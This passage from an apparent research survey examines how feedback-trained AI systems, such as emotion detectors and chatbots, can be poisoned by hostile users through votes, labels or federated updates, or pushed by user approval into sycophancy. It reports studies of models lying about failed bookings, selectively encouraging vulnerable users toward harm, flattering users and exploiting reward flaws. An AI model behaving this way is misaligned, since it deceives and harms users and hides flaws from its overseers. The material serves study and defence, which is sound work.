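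A simple correction for noisy phone lines shows how this can happen. Suppose the anger detector processes 32 recordings at a time and expects their average loudness to be 0.34. If a batch is louder than that, the system assumes the line is noisy and lowers every recording by the difference. Three hostile callers who scream at 1.0 instead of speaking at the usual level raise the batch average by about 0.06:

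$$\frac{3 \times (1.0 - 0.34)}{32} \approx 0.06$$

The system therefore subtracts 0.06 from everyone's loudness. An angry caller at 0.55 now counts as 0.49, below the original boundary of 0.5. Without labelling anything, the three screamers have made the detector miss that caller's anger, although it will still flag the screamers themselves.

In this version the effect ends with the batch, because the system calculates a new correction for each one. The effect lasts longer if the method also updates the model's parameters, as entropy minimisation does. If the method keeps running averages, the effect outlasts the batch but fades as new recordings outweigh the hostile ones.

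Wu and colleagues gave their attacker advantages, including knowledge of the model and access to the other pictures in the batch. Callers would rarely know who else was on the line or how the company grouped recordings. The attack may also work less well on speech. Many of the image classifiers adapted by recalculating averages across a batch, while wav2vec 2.0, the encoder that Dong and colleagues used, normalises each recording separately, so shifting batch averages would affect it less.

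Other methods Dong and colleagues tested still let recordings influence one another. With LAME, for example, a hostile recording could change the label of a similar recording. Adapting to each caller separately would prevent this, but each batch would then take longer to fill.

### Federated learning

Some companies train models without collecting users' recordings. In federated learning, each user's device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the parameters. A central server then averages the changes from $K$ devices and applies the result to the shared model:

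$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the change sent by device $k$. This method could suit a car that monitors its driver's emotions, since the pictures of the driver's face could stay in the car. It would help a support line less, because callers' voices reach the company anyway.

Averaging protects the model only if every device sends changes of a similar size. With 100 devices, an ordinary change from one of them has 1% of the influence. But an attacker who controls one device can send a change 100 times the usual size, which offsets the averaging and moves the model about as far as all the other devices combined.

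The server can prevent this by shrinking any change above a set limit. With 100 devices, each can then contribute at most 1% of the largest possible update. This doesn't stop an attacker who controls many devices or sends small harmful changes over a long time. It also shrinks changes from honest users whose data differ most from everyone else's, such as a driver whose face the model has consistently misread.

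The privacy that federated learning provides makes an attack harder to investigate. On the support line, a rater can listen to a suspicious call and reject its label, but in federated learning the company sees only a long list of numbers from each device and can't check whether the driver was really angry. It can test the combined model on a reference set of trusted labelled examples kept out of training, but this will catch a backdoor only if the examples happen to contain the trigger.

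### Changing a model with votes

Chatbots often ask users to vote on their answers, and developers may use the votes for training. Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a single user could permanently change a language model using only prompts and votes. After training on the votes, the model was more likely to give the attacker's chosen answers, even to people who had not used the attacker's prompts. The researchers used this method to make the model state false facts, write code with security flaws and spread fake financial news.

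Such attacks can work partly because most people rarely vote, as with BlenderBot 3. Suppose honest users vote on 5% of the replies they receive, while hostile users receive only 0.5% of all replies but vote on all of those. The hostile users then cast about 9% of the votes, 18 times their share of the replies.

Hostile users' share of the votes can be much higher on an obscure subject, because they only have to outvote the other users who vote on that subject. If nobody else asks about a small company, one user can cast every vote on what the model says about it. Developers who check the overall share of suspicious votes would see almost nothing unusual.

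This kind of attacker can do less with an emotion detector. It only chooses among a few labels, so users can't teach it a new fact or make it write harmful code. Callers to the support line could also influence it only indirectly, through star ratings that the company turns into emotion labels. But false ratings could still do damage where the company has little other data. If only twenty callers who speak a minority language rate their calls honestly in a quarter, thirty false ratings on calls in that language would outnumber them. The detector could then learn to label ordinary speech in that language as angry. Its scores for everyone else would barely change, because thirty ratings are a tiny share of the company's total.

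## Telling a hostile user from an unusual one

The phone company could protect its detector by leaving hostile callers' labels out of the training data. It would first have to identify those callers from little more than their recordings and the labels they chose. Researchers have built filters that do this fairly well for chat messages, mostly in tests with simulated liars. Filtering emotion labels is harder because honest people so often disagree about emotion.

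### The SafetyMix benchmark

Ju and colleagues built SafetyMix to measure how well a classifier can learn from users when half of them are hostile. The classifier had to sort chat messages into safe and unsafe. Each simulated user supplied and labeled about ten messages from an earlier collection. The researchers used only 200 training messages, or about 20 users' worth, because the task would otherwise have been too easy. They knew the correct labels, so they could make users lie in controlled ways.

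"Helpers" always labelled correctly. The other users came in six types:

| User type | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Troll | Ordinary | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Master troll | Written to fool a classifier | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | Random 80% of the time |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and difficult | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and difficult | Always "unsafe" |
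| Gaslight troll | Only difficult unsafe ones | Always "safe" |

A difficult unsafe message might be abusive without containing a single swear word.

Most of the filters start by using a model to check the labels. The researchers divided the training data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and used it to predict the labels in the part left out. Filtering by example removes each message whose label differs from the prediction. Filtering by user counts how often a person's labels differ and discards everything from anyone above a limit. A combined filter discards everything from the users whose labels differ most often, then filters the remaining messages by example.

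The table gives the final classifier's error in percent, averaged so that safe and unsafe messages count equally. Guessing would give an error of 50%. The "perfect filter" used the researchers' knowledge of who had lied.

| Filter | Helpers only | Troll | Master troll | Lazy troll | Safe troll | Unsafe troll | Gaslight troll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 31 | 29 | 16 | 21 | 22 | 21 |
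| By example | 5 | 19 | 18 | 8 | 20 | 21 | 31 |
| By user | 6 | 23 | 23 | 13 | 20 | 21 | 38 |
| Combined | 5 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 28 |
| Soft score | 4 | 15 | 14 | 9 | 17 | 21 | 30 |
| Perfect filter | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

With standard trolls, the combined filter cut the error from 31% to 12%, close to the 8% a perfect filter achieved. Discarding all of a user's messages worked less well than removing single messages, because even a troll labelled one message in five correctly and the classifier had little data to spare.

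The filters also discarded a lot of good data. Against standard trolls, the combined filter removed 83% of the bad examples, but 46% of the examples it removed were good. When all the users were helpers, most filters made the classifier slightly worse.

The soft score in the table avoids an all-or-nothing decision about each user. It gives message $x$ the score

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha\, f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(x)$$

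Here $f(x)$ is the trust in the message, meaning the probability that the checking model gives to the user's label. The term $g(x)$ is the average trust in the user's other messages, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a message has a trust of 0.6, and the user's other messages average 0.2, the score is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. With a cut-off of 0.5, the message would have passed by itself, but the filter would remove it because of the user's record.

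In this formula, the user's record has no effect when $\alpha$ is 1. The paper's text says this happens at 0, which would be true only if $\alpha$ multiplied the user's average instead. Anyone who reuses the method should check which version their code follows.

### Why gaslight trolls defeated the filters

No method did better against gaslight trolls than training without any defence, and most did worse. The most likely reason is that the checking model had also been trained on the trolls' data. Half of its training data marked subtle abuse as safe, so its labels tended to match the trolls' and contradict those of helpers who had correctly marked messages unsafe. The filtering records fit this explanation. Filtering by example caught only 12% of the gaslight trolls' examples, and 71% of what it removed was sound. Ju and colleagues suggest, more cautiously, that the filters struggled because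 the training data contained no difficult unsafe messages with correct labels.

The result of filtering by user is harder to explain. The filter removed 63% of the gaslight trolls' examples and nothing else, yet produced the highest error, 38%. The paper gives no specific reason. With so few training messages, the exact figure may not mean much.

A support line could face a similar attack from callers who speak with quiet anger and mark every call "not angry". The detector probably already has trouble recognizing quiet anger, so these labels would match its predictions. The company would do better to check the labels with a model that had never been trained on data from its callers.

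Ju and colleagues used an outside model of this kind in their test on real conversations with BlenderBot 3. They took 527 messages from users in 81 conversations and labeled each by the majority verdict of three crowdworkers. An existing safety classifier then scored the messages. Combining each message's score with the average for the same user's other messages identified poor messages more accurately than using each message's score alone.

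This result supports looking at a user's whole record, because it shows that people who send one bad message tend to send more. But the users hadn't labelled anything, so it doesn't show that a filter can recognise false labels.

### Having several people label the same message

The SafetyMix filters work best when honest users outnumber liars, or at least agree with one another more than the liars do. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) proposed a method that can work even when most users are liars. The method comes from essay marking, where several examiners grade the same essay and a statistical model corrects for those who are too strict or too lenient.

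When several users label each message, latent class analysis can estimate each user's labeling habits from the labels alone, without the messages' content. It assumes that the messages belong to two hidden groups, and that each user has a certain probability of labeling a message "unsafe" in each group. The method starts with a rough grouping of the messages, estimates every user's probabilities from it, uses those probabilities to improve the grouping, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

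A simplified version shows why lies can be useful. Suppose user $j$ labels correctly with probability $a_j$, whichever group the message is in. If a share $\pi$ of all messages are unsafe, then for one message

$$\log\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_j s_j \log\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}$$

where $s_j$ is $+1$ if the user said "unsafe" and $-1$ if the user said "safe". A helper who is right 95% of the time adds 2.94 in the direction of the label. A troll who lies 95% of the time adds 2.94 in the opposite direction, so the troll's "safe" is as good evidence as a helper's "unsafe". If four such trolls say "safe" and one helper says "unsafe", a majority vote gives the wrong answer. With 30% of messages unsafe, the formula gives odds of about a million to one that the message is unsafe.

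Ilagan tested the method with 200 messages and 50 simulated users. Five users labelled each message, so each user labelled 20 on average. Trolls made up 50% or 90% of the users and corrupted 80% or 95% of their labels, while helpers made mistakes 5% of the time. When corrupting a label, "diligent" trolls gave the opposite of the right one and "lazy" trolls answered at random. When 90% of users were trolls who corrupted 95% of their labels, the method was highly accurate and always beat majority voting if the trolls were diligent, but it was highly inaccurate if they were lazy.

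Random answers are worse than consistent lies, which can be reversed to recover the truth. A user who answers at random 95% of the time is right 52.5% of the time, which adds only 0.10 in the formula. With 45 such users out of 50, about 58% of the messages would have no helper among their five raters.

The labels alone can't show which group is unsafe. The pattern of answers would be the same if the helpers were trolls, the trolls were helpers, and the safe and unsafe groups were switched. Ilagan therefore assumes that the larger group is safe. The company running the support line could similarly assume that most calls are not angry, which is reasonable for a random sample. The assumption would be risky for calls that the detector had flagged, because most of those might really be angry, and the company would then get every label backwards.

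The method also needs at least twice as many messages as users and must leave out anyone who always gives the same answer. Callers would have to listen to strangers' calls, which raises the privacy concerns that Ilagan acknowledges. The company could use its own staff instead, but it would then be relying on hired raters rather than callers.

Latent class analysis, at least in this form, also assumes that each item has one true label. For emotion, that often isn't so.

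### Honest disagreement

*Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (2022) reports how often three raters agreed on the IEMOCAP recordings. Only two of the three agreed on 51% of the recordings, and another 25% had no single most popular label. All three agreed on only about a quarter, even though none of them was trying to sabotage anything.

Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, studied why raters disagree about the emotions in a text. Two research assistants labelled 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with up to three emotions each. Their first labels matched on 42% of the passages, but they shared at least one label on 62%. When one chose anger, the other was 2.4 times as likely as usual to choose disgust. Much of their disagreement was therefore about the boundaries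 between emotions.

A third assistant labelled only 184 passages. Counting the blanks as answers made the assistant's agreement with the others look about a fifth as high as it was on the passages they had all labelled. A company would make the same mistake if it took a caller not pressing "I was not angry" as a sign of anger.

Some differences between raters persist from one item to the next. Öhman and colleagues also studied the 82 people who labelled GoEmotions, the set of Reddit comments that Ferdinan and Kocoń used in their experiment with lying annotators. Some people regularly chose more emotions than others for the same comments. After allowing for this, individuals still differed in which neighbouring emotions, such as anger and annoyance, they combined.

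A serious problem with filtering by user is that it can mistake unusual users for hostile ones. SafetyMix's filters treat repeated disagreement as a sign of hostility, because its helpers never made a mistake. On a support line, a caller who doesn't count irritation as anger would also disagree with the detector repeatedly, and always in the same direction.

When a user and the detector disagree, the detector may be wrong. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), 20 people talked to an Alexa-based assistant and reported how they felt. Software that read their faces matched these reports 23.8% of the time, even though the researchers left out feelings it had no label for. Random guessing would have matched 16.7%. When people said they were paying attention, the software usually labelled them as disgusted. An honest user would have contradicted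 the software about 76% of the time, close to the 80% rate at which SafetyMix's standard trolls lied. Analysing the users' words matched more of the reports, but only 45%.

Sarcasm causes a similar problem. A caller who has been transferred for the third time might say "Oh, wonderful, thank you so much." If the detector relies on the words, it will score the call as happy, and a truthful "angry" label will look like an attempt to corrupt it. Such a detector will also score playful insults as angry, so a truthful "happy" label will look equally suspicious. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "You're a fool", which White readers may take as an insult but is often banter in African American communities.

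### People whose expression is rare in the data

Dorn and colleagues tested emotion models on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them rich in features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The reference labels came only from African American raters who spoke the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular text model, wrongly found anger in 25% of the tweets with few or no AAVE features and in 60% of those with many. On most emotions, the better models also agreed more with raters who didn't speak the dialect than with those who did. The study had only three dialect-speaking raters, and because they judged other people's tweets, it doesn't show what the writers felt.

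Voices pose the same difficulty. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, reports that raters judge speakers less reliably the further the speakers' culture is from their own. In *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026), Chinese and German listeners differed in how readily they heard sadness. If all the phone company's raters came from one country, they might reject honest labels from callers from another.

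Autistic people may also express emotions in ways that others misread. In *How neurotypical listeners recognize emotions expressed through vocal cues* (Gibson, Schmidt-Kassow and Paulmann, 2023), 53 listeners heard sentences spoken by six autistic and six non-autistic people. They were worse at recognising every emotion when the speaker was an autistic man, but had trouble mainly with fear when the speaker was an autistic woman. The study is too small to establish how large the difference is among autistic people generally.

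Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatching Expressions*, used motion capture to record 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults posing emotions. To show anger, the autistic participants used their mouths more and their eyebrows less. Their smiles were smaller and did not reach the eyes. A system that relied on lowered brows to detect anger would probably miss anger in some of these participants. An older study, *The Performance of Emotion Classifiers for Children With Parent-Reported Autism*, tested four commercial face-reading services on autistic children. None recognised more than a third of the video frames showing disgust or anger.

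Knowing which group a user belongs to isn't enough to judge their labels, because emotions can be much easier to recognize in some members than in others. *The Dysarthric Expressed Emotional Database (DEED)* covers people with dysarthria, a condition in which weak or poorly controlled muscles affect speech. Listeners identified the emotions of four such speakers with accuracies of 23%, 40%, 43% and 56%, compared with 51–64% for eight typical speakers. A looser rule for accepting labels from everyone with dysarthria would be unnecessary for the clearest of the four and might still reject truthful labels from the least clear.

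Face-reading software has made errors of this kind too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) records a 2018 test in which services from Face++ and Microsoft attributed more negative emotions to Black basketball players than to white players. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) found that models trained on adults did poorly on children, mainly because of the final step, which turns facial features into emotions. Retraining that step on children's faces greatly improved the results. A filter that threw out children's labels for disagreeing with the old model would remove the data needed to fix it.

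### Poisoning exchanged for exclusion

SpanEmo's error rates show what a filter might do to honest users. Suppose a company uses SpanEmo to check the labels people give to the messages they submit, and removes anyone whose labels disagree with it too often. If none of the messages are angry, an honest person who writes General American English will disagree with SpanEmo on 25% of them, and an honest AAVE writer on 60%.

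Now suppose a hostile user who writes General American English falsely marks 80% of the messages angry. This user will disagree with SpanEmo on only 65% of them, because SpanEmo's own false alarms sometimes agree with the lies. If the errors on different messages are independent, these are the shares of each group that the company would remove:

| Company removes a user after | Honest, General American English | Honest, AAVE | Hostile, General American English |
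|---|---|---|---|
| 5 disagreements in 10 | 8% | 83% | 91% |
| 6 disagreements in 10 | 2% | 63% | 75% |
| 7 disagreements in 10 | 0.4% | 38% | 51% |
| 8 disagreements in 10 | 0.04% | 17% | 26% |

The strictest rule catches most liars but also removes most honest AAVE writers. About three-quarters of liars get past the most lenient rule, which spares most honest people. Collecting more labels would help only slowly, because telling a rate of 60% from one of 65%, with 5% errors in each direction, takes about a thousand labels per person. A hostile user who wrote in AAVE would disagree with SpanEmo only 44% of the time, so they would look more trustworthy than an honest AAVE writer.

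A more accurate model would help a lot. GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, wrongly labeled about 12% of the tweets as angry overall, although its rate was 2.8 times as high for AAVE. If that means about 20% for AAVE, the strictest rule would remove about 3% of honest AAVE writers and still catch nearly all the liars. But these error rates are measured against readers' labels, and even the company's best model may be wrong far more often about what callers felt.

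Excluding honest people also makes the detector's errors last longer. It would keep wrongly labeling certain callers' voices as angry, and the company would discard those callers' corrections because they contradicted the detector's labels. A per-user model could apply a caller's correction to that caller alone, so the company wouldn't have to decide whether to use it in training the detector for everyone else.

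In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found that common filters remove honest dissenters. They used two datasets, neither involving emotion, in which earlier researchers had identified the careless or dishonest raters ("spammers"). In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, rated the safety of chatbot conversations. The other was a survey of 207 online workers, including 40 spammers.

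Three filters ranked raters by reliability, based on the raters' answers. Removing the lowest-ranked 2–4% gave the best results. Removing more than about 5% moved the average ratings further from those of the honest raters. But 15% of the people in the first collection were spammers, so even a filter that removed only spammers would have missed two-thirds of them if it stopped at 5%.

Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas many filters are designed to catch random answers. But removing everyone who always gives the same answer would be a mistake on the support line. If honest callers press a button only when the detector has wrongly flagged them as angry, all their labels will be "not angry".

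Another approach is to let different groups have different correct answers. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates each rater's reliability and infers a separate label for each group of raters. In simulations with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, it recovered most of the minority's true labels even when the groups often disagreed, while older methods increasingly gave the minority the majority's labels. Its estimates of raters' reliability had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a widely used earlier method.

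This is a promising way to keep honest dissent, but it requires knowing which group each rater belongs to. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could infer groups from behaviour instead. That could backfire if the hostile users all give the same false labels, because they would look like a minority with its own consistent view, and the model would preserve their labels. Asking people about themselves is safer only if they answer truthfully. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) found that questions about raters' online experiences could replace much of the demographic information when predicting ratings of offensive text, but a hostile user could lie about those too.

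### Fake accounts and patient attackers

Filtering by user works only if the company can tell which labels come from the same person. An attacker who opens a new account for every label has no record to check. The company would then have to judge each label on its own, which in SafetyMix gave an error of 19% against standard trolls, compared with 12% for the combined filter. It could ignore labels from new accounts, but then it would learn nothing from honest people who phone once a year.

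A phone company is better placed than most to prevent this, because its callers usually have a contract and a number. People can use an avatar like Emma without an account, so it has no such protection. Limiting how much one account can contribute helps only if accounts are hard to get.

Fake accounts could also mislead latent class analysis. Ilagan's diligent trolls were detectable because their lies depended on the correct answer. Suppose instead that 45 of 50 accounts marked a call "angry" whenever the caller had a certain regional accent. Accent would then be the strongest pattern in the labels, and the method would probably divide the calls by accent instead of anger. Ilagan didn't test an attack like this.

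A more patient attacker could build up a good record first. Suppose a caller gives 100 honest labels, each with a trust of 0.9, and then starts giving false ones, each with a trust of 0.2. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and a cut-off of 0.5, a filter using the soft score would accept a false label as long as the average trust of the caller's other labels was at least 0.8. The caller could get 17 false labels into the training data before the filter began to reject them.

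Seventeen lies may do little harm after 100 honest labels, unless they all concern something rare, such as a backdoor's trigger phrase or a language that few callers speak. The company could catch the attacker sooner by giving recent labels more weight. But it would also be quicker to distrust an honest caller whose speech had changed after a stroke, when that caller's corrections would be most useful.

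## When the training signal is the user's approval or mood

Suppose the phone company hands some calls to an automated agent and trains it on the anger detector's scores. Replies are rewarded if the caller sounds calmer afterwards, so the emotion reading becomes a number the agent is trained to improve. This can go wrong even if no caller fakes an emotion, because callers may sound happiest when the agent flatters them or promises a refund it can't give. If learning from ordinary approval does comparable harm, hostile users may not be the main danger.

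### How a reading becomes a reward

The agent replies, the caller reacts, the detector scores the reaction, and training makes replies that led to good scores more likely. This is reinforcement learning, which Suhr and Artzi also used for their card game, but here the detector's score replaces the player's button presses.

Let $a$ be how angry the caller really is after the reply, and $e$ the detector's error, so that the detector reports $a + e$. If the reward is highest when the reported anger is lowest, then

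$$r = 1 - (a + e)$$

Training can raise $r$ by teaching the agent to calm the caller, which lowers $a$, or to make an angry caller sound calm, which lowers $e$. The reward is the same either way. If the detector misses quiet anger, an agent that wears callers down until they answer in monosyllables will score well. The agent could learn to exploit the detector's errors even if the detector never changes, and it would have thousands of calls in which to find them. Even a real fall in $a$ doesn't mean the bill has been corrected.

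Training has already led an emotion-recognition model to exploit a flaw in its reward in a similar way. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model trained to name emotions in its own words. The scoring rule ignored synonyms, and each extra word gave the model another chance of matching the correct answer, so it began producing long lists of emotions. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a penalty for listing too many words. They could see the problem easily because they could compare the lists with reference labels, which the support line lacks.

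### Performed emotion

Users can also manipulate the training signal. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) proposed learning from facial expressions, tone of voice and gestures, which it described as signals people "naturally emit" around others. People may behave less naturally once they know a machine is acting on those signals.

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues tested this on visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam. The visitors trained a video-game character by pressing keys to approve or disapprove of what it did, and 498 of them gave usable data. The researchers told some visitors that their faces would train the character as well, although only the keys did. These visitors exaggerated their expressions. From two seconds of video, a neural network could tell their approval from disapproval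 70% of the time, compared with 66% for visitors who hadn't been told. Among visitors who could see a leaderboard, the figures were 78% and 73%.

The exaggeration helped here because the visitors wanted the character to learn, but a caller might exaggerate anger to get money off the bill. Suppose the agent's reward is the fall in the anger score during the call. If a calm caller goes from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is 0.1. If another caller feigns rage at 0.9 and drops to 0.1 as soon as the agent offers a £20 credit, the reward is 0.8. Training will favour offering credits to callers who sound furious, and calm callers with the same complaint will get nothing unless they start to shout too.

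The company could reward only the final score, so that an angry start earned no bonus, but a caller feigning anger could still refuse to calm down until the credit arrived. Such a caller need not be hostile to the system, and the detector may be right that the voice sounds angry.

Sincere expressions can also mislead the system. Li and colleagues point out that someone may smile for reasons that have nothing to do with the machine. In a simulation, they replaced the key presses with the network's predictions. For the group whose faces were easiest to read, the character learned about half as well as it did from the true approvals and disapprovals. For the other groups, it did only a little better than with random feedback.

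### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too focused on pleasing users. It flattered them, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened and didn't blame hostile users in either.

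In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on relying too much on short-term feedback. In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreement. Neither account reports a version trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem the ratings caused.

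Adding a reward can change a model's behaviour quite suddenly. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 on both. If the total is the main reward plus $w$ times approval, the flattering reply wins when

$$0.7 + 0.7w > 0.8 + 0.4w, \qquad \text{or } w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Training switches from favouring the candid reply to favouring the flattering one just above that weight. Several small changes can together cause this switch, even if each looks harmless when tested alone.

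OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, and users liked the update in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. Since the model had been trained on user approval, testing it by user approval was unlikely to reveal sycophancy.

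OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, let bad behaviour block a launch even when users seemed happy, take hands-on testing more seriously and give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Later work suggests that users' ratings can reward potentially disempowering conversations as well as flattery. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for their potential to disempower people, which roughly means leaving them less able to judge or act for themselves. Those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) offers a theory of how training strengthens such a preference. If agreeable replies earn more reward on average, the model drifts toward agreement.

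### How a model learns to target a few users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the four settings, users talked about personal problems as if to a therapist, booked tickets, asked whether to try something risky, or asked political questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users, though GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings in one setting.

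When every user rewarded the wrong behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, and told people that failed bookings had gone through. Users couldn't see the booking error message and tended to react badly when the model mentioned it, so lying earned better ratings. This case is the closest to the support line, where a caller falsely told that their bill has been corrected will also sound pleased until the next bill arrives.

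In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In the main experiment, the descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints.

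If vulnerable users make up a share $q$ of the total, the average reward is

$$J = q\,R_{\text{vulnerable}} + (1-q)\,R_{\text{others}}$$

A model that can tell the groups apart can raise the first term without lowering the second. Making $q$ smaller weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor that nobody planted, triggered by the way a vulnerable person talks. A company that sampled replies at random would notice few problems, because 98% of the replies would go to other people.

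Filtering gave mixed results. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, which reduced harm in some settings. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. Jin and colleagues' result was more encouraging, since screening accounted for most of the benefit of learning from complaints.

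The experiment's main weakness is that all the feedback was simulated. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the reactions were unrealistic, particularly in the setting where users took a harmful risk and then enjoyed it. But they found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

### Training on emotion scores

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used mood itself as the reward. Their team at Tencent had a language model play 500 users, each with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulated user updated a mood score between 0 and 100. The reward for the whole conversation was the final score $e_T$ divided by 100:

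$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with the user in a very bad mood fell from 76% to 9%, while the model's maths score fell by only about a point.

The trained model praised and empathised with users much more often, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues regard this as genuine empathy and argue that the model wasn't gaming the reward, because its replies didn't simply get longer. But a model can game a mood score without writing more, for instance by agreeing with everyone. By default, the same language model simulated the users in both training and testing, so part of the gain may reflect skill at pleasing that simulator.

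Training with a second simulated user, who was more demanding and more reserved about its feelings, produced worse models. The best design scored 66.4 with this user, and a version that didn't write out its reasoning before replying scored 19.8, down from 61.7 with the first user. An agent trained on callers' moods might likewise learn mostly from callers who show their feelings.

*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the trained model on simulated users who manipulated it, escalated or demanded unconditional validation. The model achieved a mood score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. However, it was not measurably better at tracking what the users felt, which is the task an emotion detector is built for.

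In the original RLVER pool, 24.6% of the simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. In the most informative follow-up, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied this share from zero to 50%. They then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

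Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. That figure rose by about three percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, or by more than four according to a second judge. It didn't rise when training included no validation-seekers. Asking for honesty barely reduced the increase, which was 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made no request.

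The model might have lost the ability to tell who was at fault, or it might have started letting more people off. Zhang and colleagues separated the two with a standard method from psychology. Let $H$ be the share of blameless posters whom the model clears and $F$ the share of at-fault posters whom it clears. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on a bell curve:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

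A higher $d'$ means that the model separates the groups better, and a lower $c$ means that it clears people more readily. The original model cleared 61% of blameless posters ($H = 0.61$) and 34% of at-fault ones ($F = 0.34$), so $d'$ was 0.69 and $c$ was 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered $c$ by 0.46 and slightly raised $d'$, so the model became more lenient with both groups but could still tell them apart. These changes imply that it cleared roughly 79% of blameless posters and 50% of at-fault ones.

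This differs from the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, probably because the model couldn't see what each user wanted. Suppose that validating someone gains a reward of $g$ from a validation-seeker and loses $l$ with anyone else. A model that can't tell them apart does better by validating both when

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,l$$

With a quarter of users seeking validation, this holds if $g$ is more than three times $l$. The gain and loss vary between conversations, so as $q$ rises, validation becomes worthwhile in a few more of them. When Zhang and colleagues stated the users' goals during training, the model did learn to target the users who wanted validation. It told at least 96% of them that they weren't at fault, whether or not they were, and became stricter with the others. This reproduces the earlier finding with a different training method and reward.

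Replacing the mood score with an overall rating of the conversation left the effect about three-quarters as large, presumably because satisfied users sounded satisfied. The rating came from a model that knew neither the user's goal nor the mood score, and whose instructions didn't mention agreement. Five of six usable public models trained for empathy also cleared more at-fault posters who had asked for honesty than the models they were built on did. That comparison is weaker, because the models differed in other ways too, and a prediction the researchers had registered in advance for two of them held for only one.

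Nobody has yet compared hostile users with users who like agreement in the same training run. Hostile votes can do things that ordinary approval can't. *LLM Hypnosis* showed, for example, that they can plant a chosen false fact. But an attack requires hostile users, often many of them, whereas every system has users who like agreement. Removing every liar from the data or filtering out false labels wouldn't solve the problem of learning from these users' approval, because it is sincere.

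### The argument for using reactions

Supporters of these signals answer that explicit ratings are scarce and miss much of what people care about. In the museum experiment, visitors pressed the keys often at first and much less later, but people keep reacting with their faces and voices without extra effort. Warmth is also hard to define in instructions for paid raters.

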